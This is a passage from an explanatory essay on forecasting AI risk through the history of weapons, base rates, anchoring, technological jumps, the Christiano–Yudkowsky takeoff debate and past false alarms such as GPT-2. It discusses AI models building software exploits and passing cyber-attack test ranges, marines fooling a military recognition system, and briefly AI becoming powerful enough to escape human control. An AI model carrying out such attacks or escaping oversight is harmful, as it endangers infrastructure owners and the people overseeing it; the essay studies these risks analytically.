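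Kenny summarises the political scientist Barry Posen's view that civilians had to push the Royal Air Force into building those defences, because supporters of bombing dominated the service. If bombers always got through, money spent on fighters would have been wasted.

The forecast was wrong about the bombers of 1940, but much less wrong about the bombers of a few years later. In July 1943 British raids killed more than 30,000 people in Hamburg, most of them in one night. In March 1945 a single American raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000. These attacks used much larger forces than the raids of 1940 and set off huge fires. Many theorists of the 1930s had expected such bombing to force a surrender within weeks, but neither Germany nor Japan surrendered that quickly.

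### Railguns, lasers and hypersonic missiles

Lin collects more recent examples of weapons that officials and manufacturers called revolutionary. One is the railgun, which uses electricity instead of gunpowder to fire a projectile at several times the speed of sound. The US Navy's prototypes reached such speeds in tests, and a Navy research official called the technology a "revolutionary leap". The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021, after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

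Test shots had shown that a railgun could fire a projectile at very high speed. But a warship needs to fire many times in a row, and the barrels wore out quickly, the guns fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. Japan has continued developing railguns, and in 2025 it fired one from a ship at a target vessel.

In 2010 the Airborne Laser, a large laser carried in a modified Boeing 747, passed a more impressive test by shooting down a ballistic missile. The Pentagon retired it soon afterwards. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, objected that it was impractical in war because it would take a fleet of such aircraft circling inside enemy airspace, waiting for launches.

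Smaller lasers have since found a use. Lin writes that no country has documented destroying an enemy target with a laser on the battlefield, but Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down enemy drones during the war with Hezbollah. Drones are slower and more fragile than ballistic missiles, and the lasers defending against them can stay on friendly ground.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. One consulting firm called them "a revolution in modern warfare". Russia has fired them at Ukraine, which has shot down many. According to Lin, those that got through did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

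Many of the enthusiastic statements Lin cites come from manufacturers, programme managers and market researchers. They are good evidence of what people said in public, but weaker evidence of independent experts' beliefs. Lin points out that a programme manager who admits to problems may lose funding to a rival, so outsiders can't tell whether the optimism is sincere.

Lin also describes how people underrated GPS. In 1977 government auditors criticised the planned satellite navigation system because its future users had not shown that they needed it. As late as the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. GPS is now part of almost every American military vehicle and weapon that moves. Lin uses the example to support Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits bombers and aircraft carriers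 well, but it gives no length for the short run, so it is little help in deciding when to start worrying.

### Early predictions of cyberwar

In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands, which showed that hackers could do physical damage. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that could cause physical destruction and loss of life.

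Cyberattacks since then have done serious damage, but not on that scale. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 the Russian attack NotPetya spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost companies an estimated $10 billion. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of cyberattacks in armed conflict and concludes that they have never been decisive on their own.

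They found that cyberattacks helped most when the attacker was already much stronger, as when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 or when Caracas lost power during an American operation in Venezuela. Even then, soldiers decided the outcome. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy systems were limited, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

The Idaho researchers had full access to a generator they had chosen, whereas an army needs to break into many different systems, make them fail at the right moment and keep them down. Bahrami and colleagues cite Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, who argues that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. A fast attack usually does less damage or is harder to control. A weakness may also be gone by the time attackers need it, because the defender has changed or repaired the system.

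Bahrami and colleagues think AI could remove many of these limits, because most of them come from a shortage of skilled people. They propose comparing how fast attackers can break systems with how fast defenders can restore them. If repairs take six hours, a power cut is a nuisance when the attacker needs a month to prepare each attack, but an attacker who can cause a new one every six hours can keep the power off.

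This is a good reason not to assume that cyberattacks will stay as limited as they have been, but it isn't evidence that they have already changed. The paper relies partly on benchmarks, which usually have no active defenders, and several of its authors work for companies that sell AI or security products. The attacks of autumn 2026 support the claim about speed and scale, but according to the NCSC they gave attackers no new capability. AI may also improve control less, since using a model doesn't guarantee that a target will still have the same weakness next month.

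### Why first versions tend to be poor

Many of these weapons were not very useful at first. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argues that this is normal for major new technologies. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. The first laser was too dim to photograph well.

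Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors trying to reach a milestone concentrate on whatever it requires and neglect everything else. The designers who adapted a First World War bomber to fly across the Atlantic needed range, so they could give up its ability to carry bombs. Once the first version exists, people can see its obvious faults and fix them, so progress is often rapid. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser.

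The atomic bomb is the main exception. The Hiroshima bomb was a crude device that fired one piece of uranium into another, and only about 1 per cent of the uranium split. It was still about 2,000 times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb. Korzekwa thinks the Manhattan Project skipped the usual useless prototype because it was rushed, secret and very short of material. The scientists had to solve the practical problems before they tested the basic idea. Even so, they disagreed widely about how powerful the explosion would be, and some expected it to fail.

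The shortage of material only partly explains the exception. A crude atomic bomb was decisive because splitting uranium releases millions of times as much energy as the same weight of conventional explosive, so even a very inefficient design could destroy a city. A technology's first version can be poor compared with later ones and still do great harm.

The pattern also depends on what people count as the first version. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was useful for pumping water out of mines, but people had built almost useless steam devices before it. Nearly any invention has a poor first version if you look back far enough. Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically and estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

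### How the errors compare

People who underrated weapons often judged the version in front of them instead of its likely successors, as the joint board did with aircraft. Someone could have predicted better aircraft by extending a trend. Rutherford's mistake was different, because a better version of the 1932 machine would still have been useless as a power source, and predicting the atomic bomb took a new idea.

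Other errors arose because a test of a single weapon can easily miss the effects of greater numbers or different tactics. Observers who saw one machine gun in a trial learned little about what hundreds of them could do when covering an unbroken line of trenches. Submarines became much more dangerous when Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, which was a change of policy more than of technology.

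People who overrated weapons more often forgot that the other side would respond. Shelters, radar and night-time blackouts made bombers less deadly than planners had assumed. Lin gives the example of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads to different targets. American officials in the early 1970s expected to keep their lead in MIRVs for a generation, but the Soviet Union soon built its own, and because its missiles were larger, they could carry more warheads.

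But a known countermeasure helps the defender only if someone provides it in time. In 1941 the British could have protected the Prince of Wales with fighters, but none were there.

Mitchell and the Navy both had expertise, but their interests pushed their judgements in opposite directions. Mitchell was campaigning for a stronger air force, while the Navy had an interest in defending the value of its battleships. Johnson was also a naval officer, but readers could check his claims because he published the number of bombs, the hits and the test conditions.

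### What carries over to AI

The time between an early demonstration and serious use varied enormously.

| Weapon | Early demonstration | Major use in war | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | Maxim's invention, 1883 | 1914 | 31 years |
| Aircraft against battleships | Ostfriesland trial, 1921 | 1941 | 20 years |
| Atomic energy | Splitting of lithium, 1932 | 1945 | 13 years |
| V-2 rocket | First successful flight, 1942 | 1944 | 2 years |
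| Submarine | First German patrol, August 1914 | September 1914 | 6 weeks |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, and some of the delay occurred because there was no war at the time. No single number in the table is a good forecast for AI.

Delays will probably be shorter for AI than for most of these weapons, because developers can copy and revise software much faster than factories can build hardware. The Germans took four years to increase their machine guns on the Marne ninefold. Anyone with a model's weights can run nine copies as soon as they have enough chips. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range and a newer one completed it, while the Navy needed two decades to turn the aircraft of 1921 into an effective carrier force.

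Defenders can revise software quickly too, though often only in principle. Lin points out that changes to military software still have to get through testing, security rules and large organisations.

Some military AI systems have also done well in demonstrations but failed in new conditions. Lin describes an experimental system that learned to spot missiles from images taken at an oblique angle. On images taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, yet it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. In another case, marines got past a system trained to recognise people walking. They did it by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes or holding a small tree in front of them. The makers had tested the system on normal movement, but an enemy has good reason to move in ways it would not recognise.

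A list like Johnson's for GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy would start with the live defenders and Windows protections that the test lacked. People could check each item as new results arrive.

A demonstration of an AI model can also be closer to real use than most of these weapons trials were. Cockcroft and Walton's machine could never have become a bomb, and the aircraft that sank the Ostfriesland could not have reached a fleet in the middle of the Pacific. An attacker with access to GPT-6.2 Astra's weights could use the same model that AISI tested.

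But the history of these weapons doesn't show how much harm AI will do. Historians can count the people killed by machine guns, submarines and bombers, and nobody has yet measured harm on that scale from any AI system.

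## Base rates and anchoring on past systems

A base rate is how often something has happened in a comparable set of past cases, known as the reference class. Anchoring means adjusting an estimate too little from a starting value, such as the previous model's performance. Using base rates and anchoring both lead to forecasts that resemble the past, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a model has failed a test, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that its successor will pass. If 12 of 40 earlier models that failed similar tests had successors that passed, the base rate is 30 per cent. Another forecaster anchors on the last model's failure, assumes that the successor is a little better, and estimates 5 per cent, using one case instead of 40. People can also anchor on a base rate, for example by staying at 30 per cent after learning that the successor has passed a harder test.

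### Why famous weapons give no base rate

Machine guns, submarines and aircraft all proved deadlier than many experts had expected. But a list of underrated weapons suffers from selection bias, because it leaves out the technologies that experts dismissed and that came to nothing. Few people write histories of those. We therefore can't tell from such a list how likely a technology is to turn lethal when experts dismiss it.

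Invented counts for 700 new technologies show how large the effect can be.

| | Became lethal | Came to nothing | Share that became lethal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| Experts took it seriously | 40 | 160 | 20% |

If experts dismissed 500 technologies and ten of them (2 per cent) became lethal, a history of underrated weapons would describe only those ten and leave out the other 490. The experts would still be fairly good judges if 20 per cent of the technologies they took seriously became lethal, which is ten times the rate for those they dismissed.

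The book would still prove that a technology can be dangerous even if experts dismiss it. Adding the other 40 lethal technologies would show that experts had missed a fifth of all the lethal ones. But calculating the chance that a dismissed technology turns lethal requires the 490 failures, and nobody has counted those for real weapons.

Lists of overrated weapons, such as Lin's examples of railguns and airborne lasers, have the opposite fault, since they leave out technologies that lived up to the excitement. Korzekwa acknowledges a similar bias in his work on first versions of technologies. Most of his cases came from a search for sudden jumps, which favoured technologies with clear measures of progress.

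### How often technologies jump

The most thorough attempt to count jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then looked for historical data on related measures, such as the length of the longest bridge, and ended up with 38 trends.

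They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, after subtracting the years that had passed since the previous record.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| More than 100 years | 15 (39%) |
| More than 100 years and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 (32%) |

Only ten events produced all the jumps in the last row, because some events affected several trends. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy an explosive releases for its weight.

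The size of such a jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Reaching that level would have taken about 5,600 years if explosives had kept doubling in effectiveness every 500 years, or about three million years if they had kept gaining the same fixed amount each century.

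Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message, but Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32 per cent is not the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. They describe their results as a loose upper bound. They also judged subjectively which jumps clearly departed from the trend, and they expect many small errors in the data.

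Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read briefly about each one and judged that 12, or 24 per cent, had shown a big jump at some point. He guessed that about a third of those, or 8 per cent of the list, would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. His sample is fairer, but his judgements were quicker and more subjective.

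A jump at some point in a technology's history is also much more likely than a jump in any particular year. Sempere rounded his estimate to 10 per cent and assumed that a technology capable of such a jump has about a 1 per cent chance of one each year. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1 per cent chance a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. For AI he raised the figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, or 0.6 per cent a year, but said he had not done this in a principled way.

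These figures don't show how often an AI model will beat its trend by several months. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on cyber tests, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, had no jump that large. But a much smaller gain can make a model dangerous if it is enough to complete an attack.

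### What happens around a jump

Anyone who tracked the right measures could have predicted some of the jumps. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough. Grace points out that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have made the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time an aircraft could cross without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped even though aircraft speed and range had both improved gradually.

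Grace also found that jumps often coincide with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She infers that someone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of pace, but her figure is the share of pace changes that came with a jump. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 had at least one that coincided with a change of pace. But those trends contained 88 jumps in total, and most of them may have left the pace unchanged. After Mythos Preview, progress on Anthropic's index continued at almost exactly the old rate.

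### Whether anyone can forecast the next advance

Smaller advances are more common, so they offer a better test of forecasting. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components to study when the best products improve. It counted an advance whenever a measure of the best products on sale rose by more than about 26 per cent.

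In 29 closely examined product capabilities, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the improvement. That figure is partly a result of the method, because every period had to start with a large gain.

A simple statistical model used four facts about each capability's history to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. A larger model added 20 indicators of the market, such as competition between manufacturers. These made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years.

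The larger model's more confident predictions were especially poor. In one group of 122 predictions, it gave advances an average chance of 24 per cent, but only 10.7 per cent of them happened. In another group of 40, the average chance was 35 per cent, and 10 per cent happened. Advances happened in about 11 per cent of all test cases, so predicting that base rate every time would have been more accurate for both groups.

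The result comes from electronic components, not AI models, and other indicators might have helped. It still gives forecasters reason to be wary of abandoning a base rate just because they have a lot of detail about a particular case.

### The argument that attack and defence stay in balance

Some writers use a base rate to argue that AI will not give attackers a lasting advantage. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite the move from swords to aircraft. One proposed explanation is that most attackers must also defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect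 their own computers.

This record is a good reason to doubt that every new technology will upset the balance. However, deaths in war are a poor measure of that balance. A weapon that helps defenders can increase deaths if generals keep attacking, as they did against machine guns. Better medicine can also hide the effect of deadlier weapons. Critics add that cannon made many castles useless, so the balance has sometimes shifted sharply even if the death rate did not.

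The proposed explanation also fails for some of the people who cause the most concern. A terrorist who wants to spread a disease doesn't have to defend a country. The lack of nuclear war since 1945 also doesn't show that nuclear weapons are easy to defend against, because only a few governments have had them and all had strong reasons not to use them.

Results can change even if attackers and defenders improve equally. Suppose each side independently picks a share x of a program's code to search and finds every flaw there. Defenders repair the flaws they find, which leaves attackers with the fraction x(1 − x) of all flaws that only they find.

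| Share of the code that each side searches | Share of flaws that only attackers find |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

Attackers have about nine times as many flaws to use when both sides increase their searching from 1 to 10 per cent, but far fewer when both go from 50 to 90 per cent. A long stable period when both sides searched very little would not have revealed either change. Real defenders also fall behind on repairs, as the backlog of flaws in open-source software shows, so attackers may keep their advantage for longer than the table suggests.

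### Choosing the reference class

A base rate depends on which past cases someone counts as comparable. AI could belong with computers, weapons, scientific discoveries or industrial revolutions, and each class gives a different base rate. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with a rival one.

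Alexander's example is a 2021 debate between Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected mostly gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who expected a sudden break. Christiano predicted that the world economy, which currently takes about 25 years to double, would double within four years before it first doubled within one. If he is right, people will see AI transforming the world before it becomes powerful enough to escape their control, but they may get little warning if Yudkowsky is right.

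| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred comparisons | Industrial Revolution, computers, ships, chess programs | Nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane, Bitcoin, the evolution of humans |
| Main reason | A slightly worse version usually comes first and has slightly less effect | A slightly worse version may have almost no effect |

Yudkowsky and Christiano's most useful disagreement was about why these comparisons should apply to AI. Yudkowsky accepted that nearly every invention has a predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must matter much. The Wright brothers built machines before their first successful aeroplane, but none was a working aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast. Chimpanzees share most of the biology behind human intelligence, yet have had far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world.

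Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. Companies do try to make AI useful, he argued, so they should find the easy improvements early and leave fewer large gaps. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still proves that a fairly small design change can improve performance in many areas at once, and that AI developers might find one.

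They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Yudkowsky counted it as a break with the trend. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that such rapid progress had been possible because people had invested extremely little in Go-playing programs. This suggests that a better reference class would consist of cases that share the supposed cause of a jump. On Christiano's account, progress in a neglected game is a poor guide to progress in a skill on which companies spend billions.

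*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* similarly treats the claim that average rates of progress show how effort turns into results as a testable argument. It contrasts this with the untestable approach of simply placing AI among the slow technologies and then demanding strong proof from anyone who disagrees.

The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky was hard to settle because both expected fairly steady progress for a while. They found one prediction they disagreed on, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

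If we take Christiano's forecast as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16 per cent, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should therefore have come to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano on this question. Christiano warned beforehand that neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad, so a smaller change would also be reasonable.

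The medal was even weaker evidence about sudden progress in general. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was much harder than any of them. The systems had become more reliable, but the competition was a poor test of whether they had gained a new ability.

### How the starting chance affects the conclusion

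The choice of reference class matters most when the evidence about a new system is thin. In the earlier example, systems that could beat defended targets were three times as likely to pass the test as systems that couldn't. Forecasters who agree on that ratio but start from different base rates will reach different conclusions.

| Starting chance | After one success | After successes on two independent tests | After successes on five independent tests |
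|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 71% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 96% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% | 99% |

After one success, the first forecaster still thinks the system is very unlikely to have the ability, while the third thinks it is more likely than not. Both can be reasoning correctly. After five successes, all three think the system probably has the ability. This requires the five tests to be independent, which repeated runs on one network are not.

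When no reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can make an estimate from each of several classes and report the range. This is more honest than choosing one class after seeing which estimate it gives. If the range is wide, another good test of the new system will usually help more than further argument about past ones.

### What experiments show about anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the irrelevant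 number.

In another of their experiments, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in rising order, and their median estimate was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Forecasters can make the same mistake with exponential growth if they work out the first step or two and guess the rest.

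Anchoring has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. For example, they told some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then asked for its height. The effects were larger than in the original study.

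Anchoring is less reliable when people decide what something is worth to them. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary number had strongly affected how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

Unlike the number on the wheel in the anchoring experiment, the previous model's score carries a lot of information, so it is sensible to start a forecast there. The mistake is to adjust too little from that score. A forecast close to the last score may be correct, so its closeness alone doesn't show that the forecaster made this mistake.

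### "The last model could not do this"

In the survey on AI progress in 2025, 421 people forecast where each measure would stand at the end of the year. Comparing the change they predicted with the actual change offers a rough check for anchoring.

| Measure | Predicted change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|
| Revenue of three AI companies | 44% |
| Cybench, security puzzles | 57% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 74% |
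| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 94% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 127% |

Anchoring on the starting values may explain some of the misses, but it can't explain all of them. If everyone had anchored, all the shares would be well below 100 per cent. Three are, including the one for hacking, but two are close to 100 and the forecast for programming moved too far. Other causes also affected the forecasts, such as the announcement during the survey that helped the mathematics forecast.

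It is also unclear whether anchoring explains the forecast of the spring 2026 expert panel, which expected METR's longest time horizon to grow more slowly than the recent trend implied. The experts may have anchored on the latest measurement, or they may have used METR's older estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, which gives almost exactly their forecast. If they used the older estimate, they chose the wrong trend, and advice to move further from the starting value would not have addressed the cause.

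A failed test gives people an especially misleading starting point because it looks like zero capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. Sol's failure revealed little about how close the model had come to finishing. A record of the steps it completed would have given forecasters a better starting point.

### "People called the last model dangerous, and nothing happened"

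This argument starts from the harm that the last model caused. That harm may have been small because the model lacked the ability to cause more, as the argument assumes, but also because the developer kept it away from attackers or because defenders used the warning to repair their systems. A month with little harm after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published the weights of an equally strong model.

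A few releases without serious harm are also a small sample. If five models each had the same chance of causing serious harm and none did, that chance could still be as high as 52 per cent, on the 95 per cent interval used earlier for test results. Successive models do not have the same chance, because each can usually do more than the one before, so five harmless releases of weaker models cannot be counted as five trials of a stronger one.

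Harmless releases should still count as evidence. If a critic predicted serious harm within six months of a release, under the access rules that actually applied, and none came, the critic's next warning deserves less confidence. The critic can't excuse every failed prediction by saying that precautions must have worked.

People can also anchor on a recent jump and expect too much. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the rate of improvement from its previous best model was 67.4 points a year. Someone who expected that rate to continue would have predicted that the next record-setting model, nine weeks later, would gain almost 12 points, but it gained 2.4.

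### Why staying near the trend often works

A forecast close to the existing trend is often the best one available. In the large forecasting tournament of 2022, neither the experts nor the superforecasters, taken individually, beat a simple trend formula. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that adding 20 plausible market indicators made predictions worse. Grace found that chess programs had improved so smoothly that a 2008 result only four years ahead of trend stood out. Rejecting every cautious forecast as anchored would have made many forecasts worse.

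A sound trend forecast, unlike an anchored one, depends on how far away the next model is. If a time horizon doubles every four months, the forecast should be eight times today's figure for a model due in a year, but twice today's figure for one due in four months. Someone who expects the next model to be "a bit better" in both cases is adjusting from the last model without using the trend. A sound forecast also gives a range based on how far earlier forecasts missed, and names developments that would make the trend unreliable, such as a new training method or a much larger model.

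A forecaster can also check an estimate by making it twice from different starting points. The first time, they start from the last model's failure and ask what has improved. The second time, they imagine that the new model succeeds and ask what would still have to go wrong. If the two estimates are far apart, the starting point is probably influencing them too much.

The best evidence of anchoring is the pattern of errors over many forecasts. A sound method will sometimes predict too much change and sometimes too little, while an anchored forecaster will keep predicting values too close to the last known one. One miss isn't enough to distinguish them. A long run of misses in that direction could also mean that the trend has changed, but either way the forecaster should start predicting values further from the last result.

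### Retesting old failures

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recommend giving each new model the tests that earlier models failed. They argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while a proven ability remains informative because later models usually add to it. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research, the best score rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 78 per cent with a model from late 2025. On Terminal-Bench Science, which has 70 tasks from real scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent.

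A change in the tools around a model is also a reason to repeat a test. In one study, experts rejected both research papers written by an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. A different system used the same model for its coding and experiments, and human reviewers rated its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. The second system's tasks were easier to score, so the comparison is not exact, but Gusev and Bernal Neira reasonably conclude that a reported limit applies to the combination of a model and its tools.

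Selection bias may affect this evidence too. Researchers are more likely to repeat a test when they expect a better score, and abandoned tests leave no second result. The rapid gains on repeated tests may therefore exaggerate how quickly AI overcomes its limits in general. Testers could check this by rerunning a random sample of old failures on each new model, first with the same budget as before and then with the best tools available. If they can repeat only a few, they should start with the failures that developers or governments still cite as reasons to think a model is safe.

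## False alarms and when to act on a warning

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was never there. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he believed it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already checked and correctly concluded that there was no such danger.

People also call a warning a false alarm whenever no harm follows, but some of those warnings were correct. A surgeon who says an operation has a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient isn't wrong when the patient survives. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Many computer programs once stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for over a decade, governments spent billions, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people then concluded the danger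 had been imaginary. It is hard to tell how much harm the repairs prevented, because some countries that did much less also had few serious failures.

Judging a past warning therefore requires knowing what probability the person gave and what would have happened without precautions. One outcome rarely shows whether the probability was right. If someone gives ten independent warnings, each of a 10 per cent risk, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the harms will happen. If 50 such warnings pass without harm, the person was almost certainly exaggerating, because the chance of that would be about one in 200 if the risks were really 10 per cent. Someone who claims 90 per cent each time loses credibility much faster, because even two misses in a row would have only a one in 100 chance. Nobody can score a warning that has no probability, date or description of the harm.

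### GPT-2 and later warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. On familiar topics, the model wrote reasonable text about half the time, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted the decision might be wrong, and expected that other researchers could build a similar model. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

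OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 with about 350 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. By then it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no sign of anyone doing so. It acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

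Withholding the full model may explain some of the lack of misuse, but probably not much. In a survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the slightly smaller version that had been public since August. If the full model had been very dangerous, the smaller version should have caused some visible trouble.

OpenAI was right that people would misuse language models, but the misuse came with later models than it had expected and partly took other forms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI had expected political disinformation, but many cases were of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the model's answers because it feared that people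 would generate long misleading articles. The limit had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts could be the greater risk.

Some later warnings described as failed predictions were policy proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations. Meta had already published the weights of a model in that range. The lower limit now looks much too cautious, but proposing an audit is different from forecasting a catastrophe. For other predictions, it is too early to say they were wrong. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, a period that ends in 2043.

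### The case against the April warnings

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led to stronger claims than OpenAI had made about GPT-2. Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that there was no evidence yet that the model had significantly changed the risk.

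Newport argued that the ability was not new. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Anthropic also said that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities, yet it still released that model to everyone. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, up from 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, which looked to Newport like solid but ordinary progress.

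The most impressive results also came from an artificial test, which left out some of Firefox's defences. Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 72 per cent of its attempts, but in 4.4 per cent without the two bugs behind almost all those successes. Newport added that, according to several people, cheap models could find the same flaws Anthropic had publicised.

Critics of AI hype add that a company's announcement is partly an advertisement to customers and investors. Restricting the model made the claims sound more serious and kept most outsiders from checking them. A company could present a model as too dangerous to sell when it was simply not ready.

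Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar charge. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and then says, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

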